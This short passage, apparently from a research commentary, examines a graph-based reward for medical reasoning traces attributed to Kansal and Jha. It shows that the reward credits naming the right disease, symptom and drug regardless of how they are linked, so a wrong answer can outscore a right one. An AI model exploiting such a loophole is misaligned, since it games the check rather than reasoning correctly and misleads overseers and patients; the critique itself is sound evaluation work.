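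This reward is based on a graph, but it doesn't depend on the links in the model's argument. A trace that names the right disease, symptom and drug gets the full reward even if it connects them wrongly. Kansal and Jha subtract 1 point for a wrong answer, add 0.1 for a right one, and add 1.5 for naming everything on the path. A wrong answer that names everything on the path can therefore score 0.5, more than a right answer that names nothing on it.
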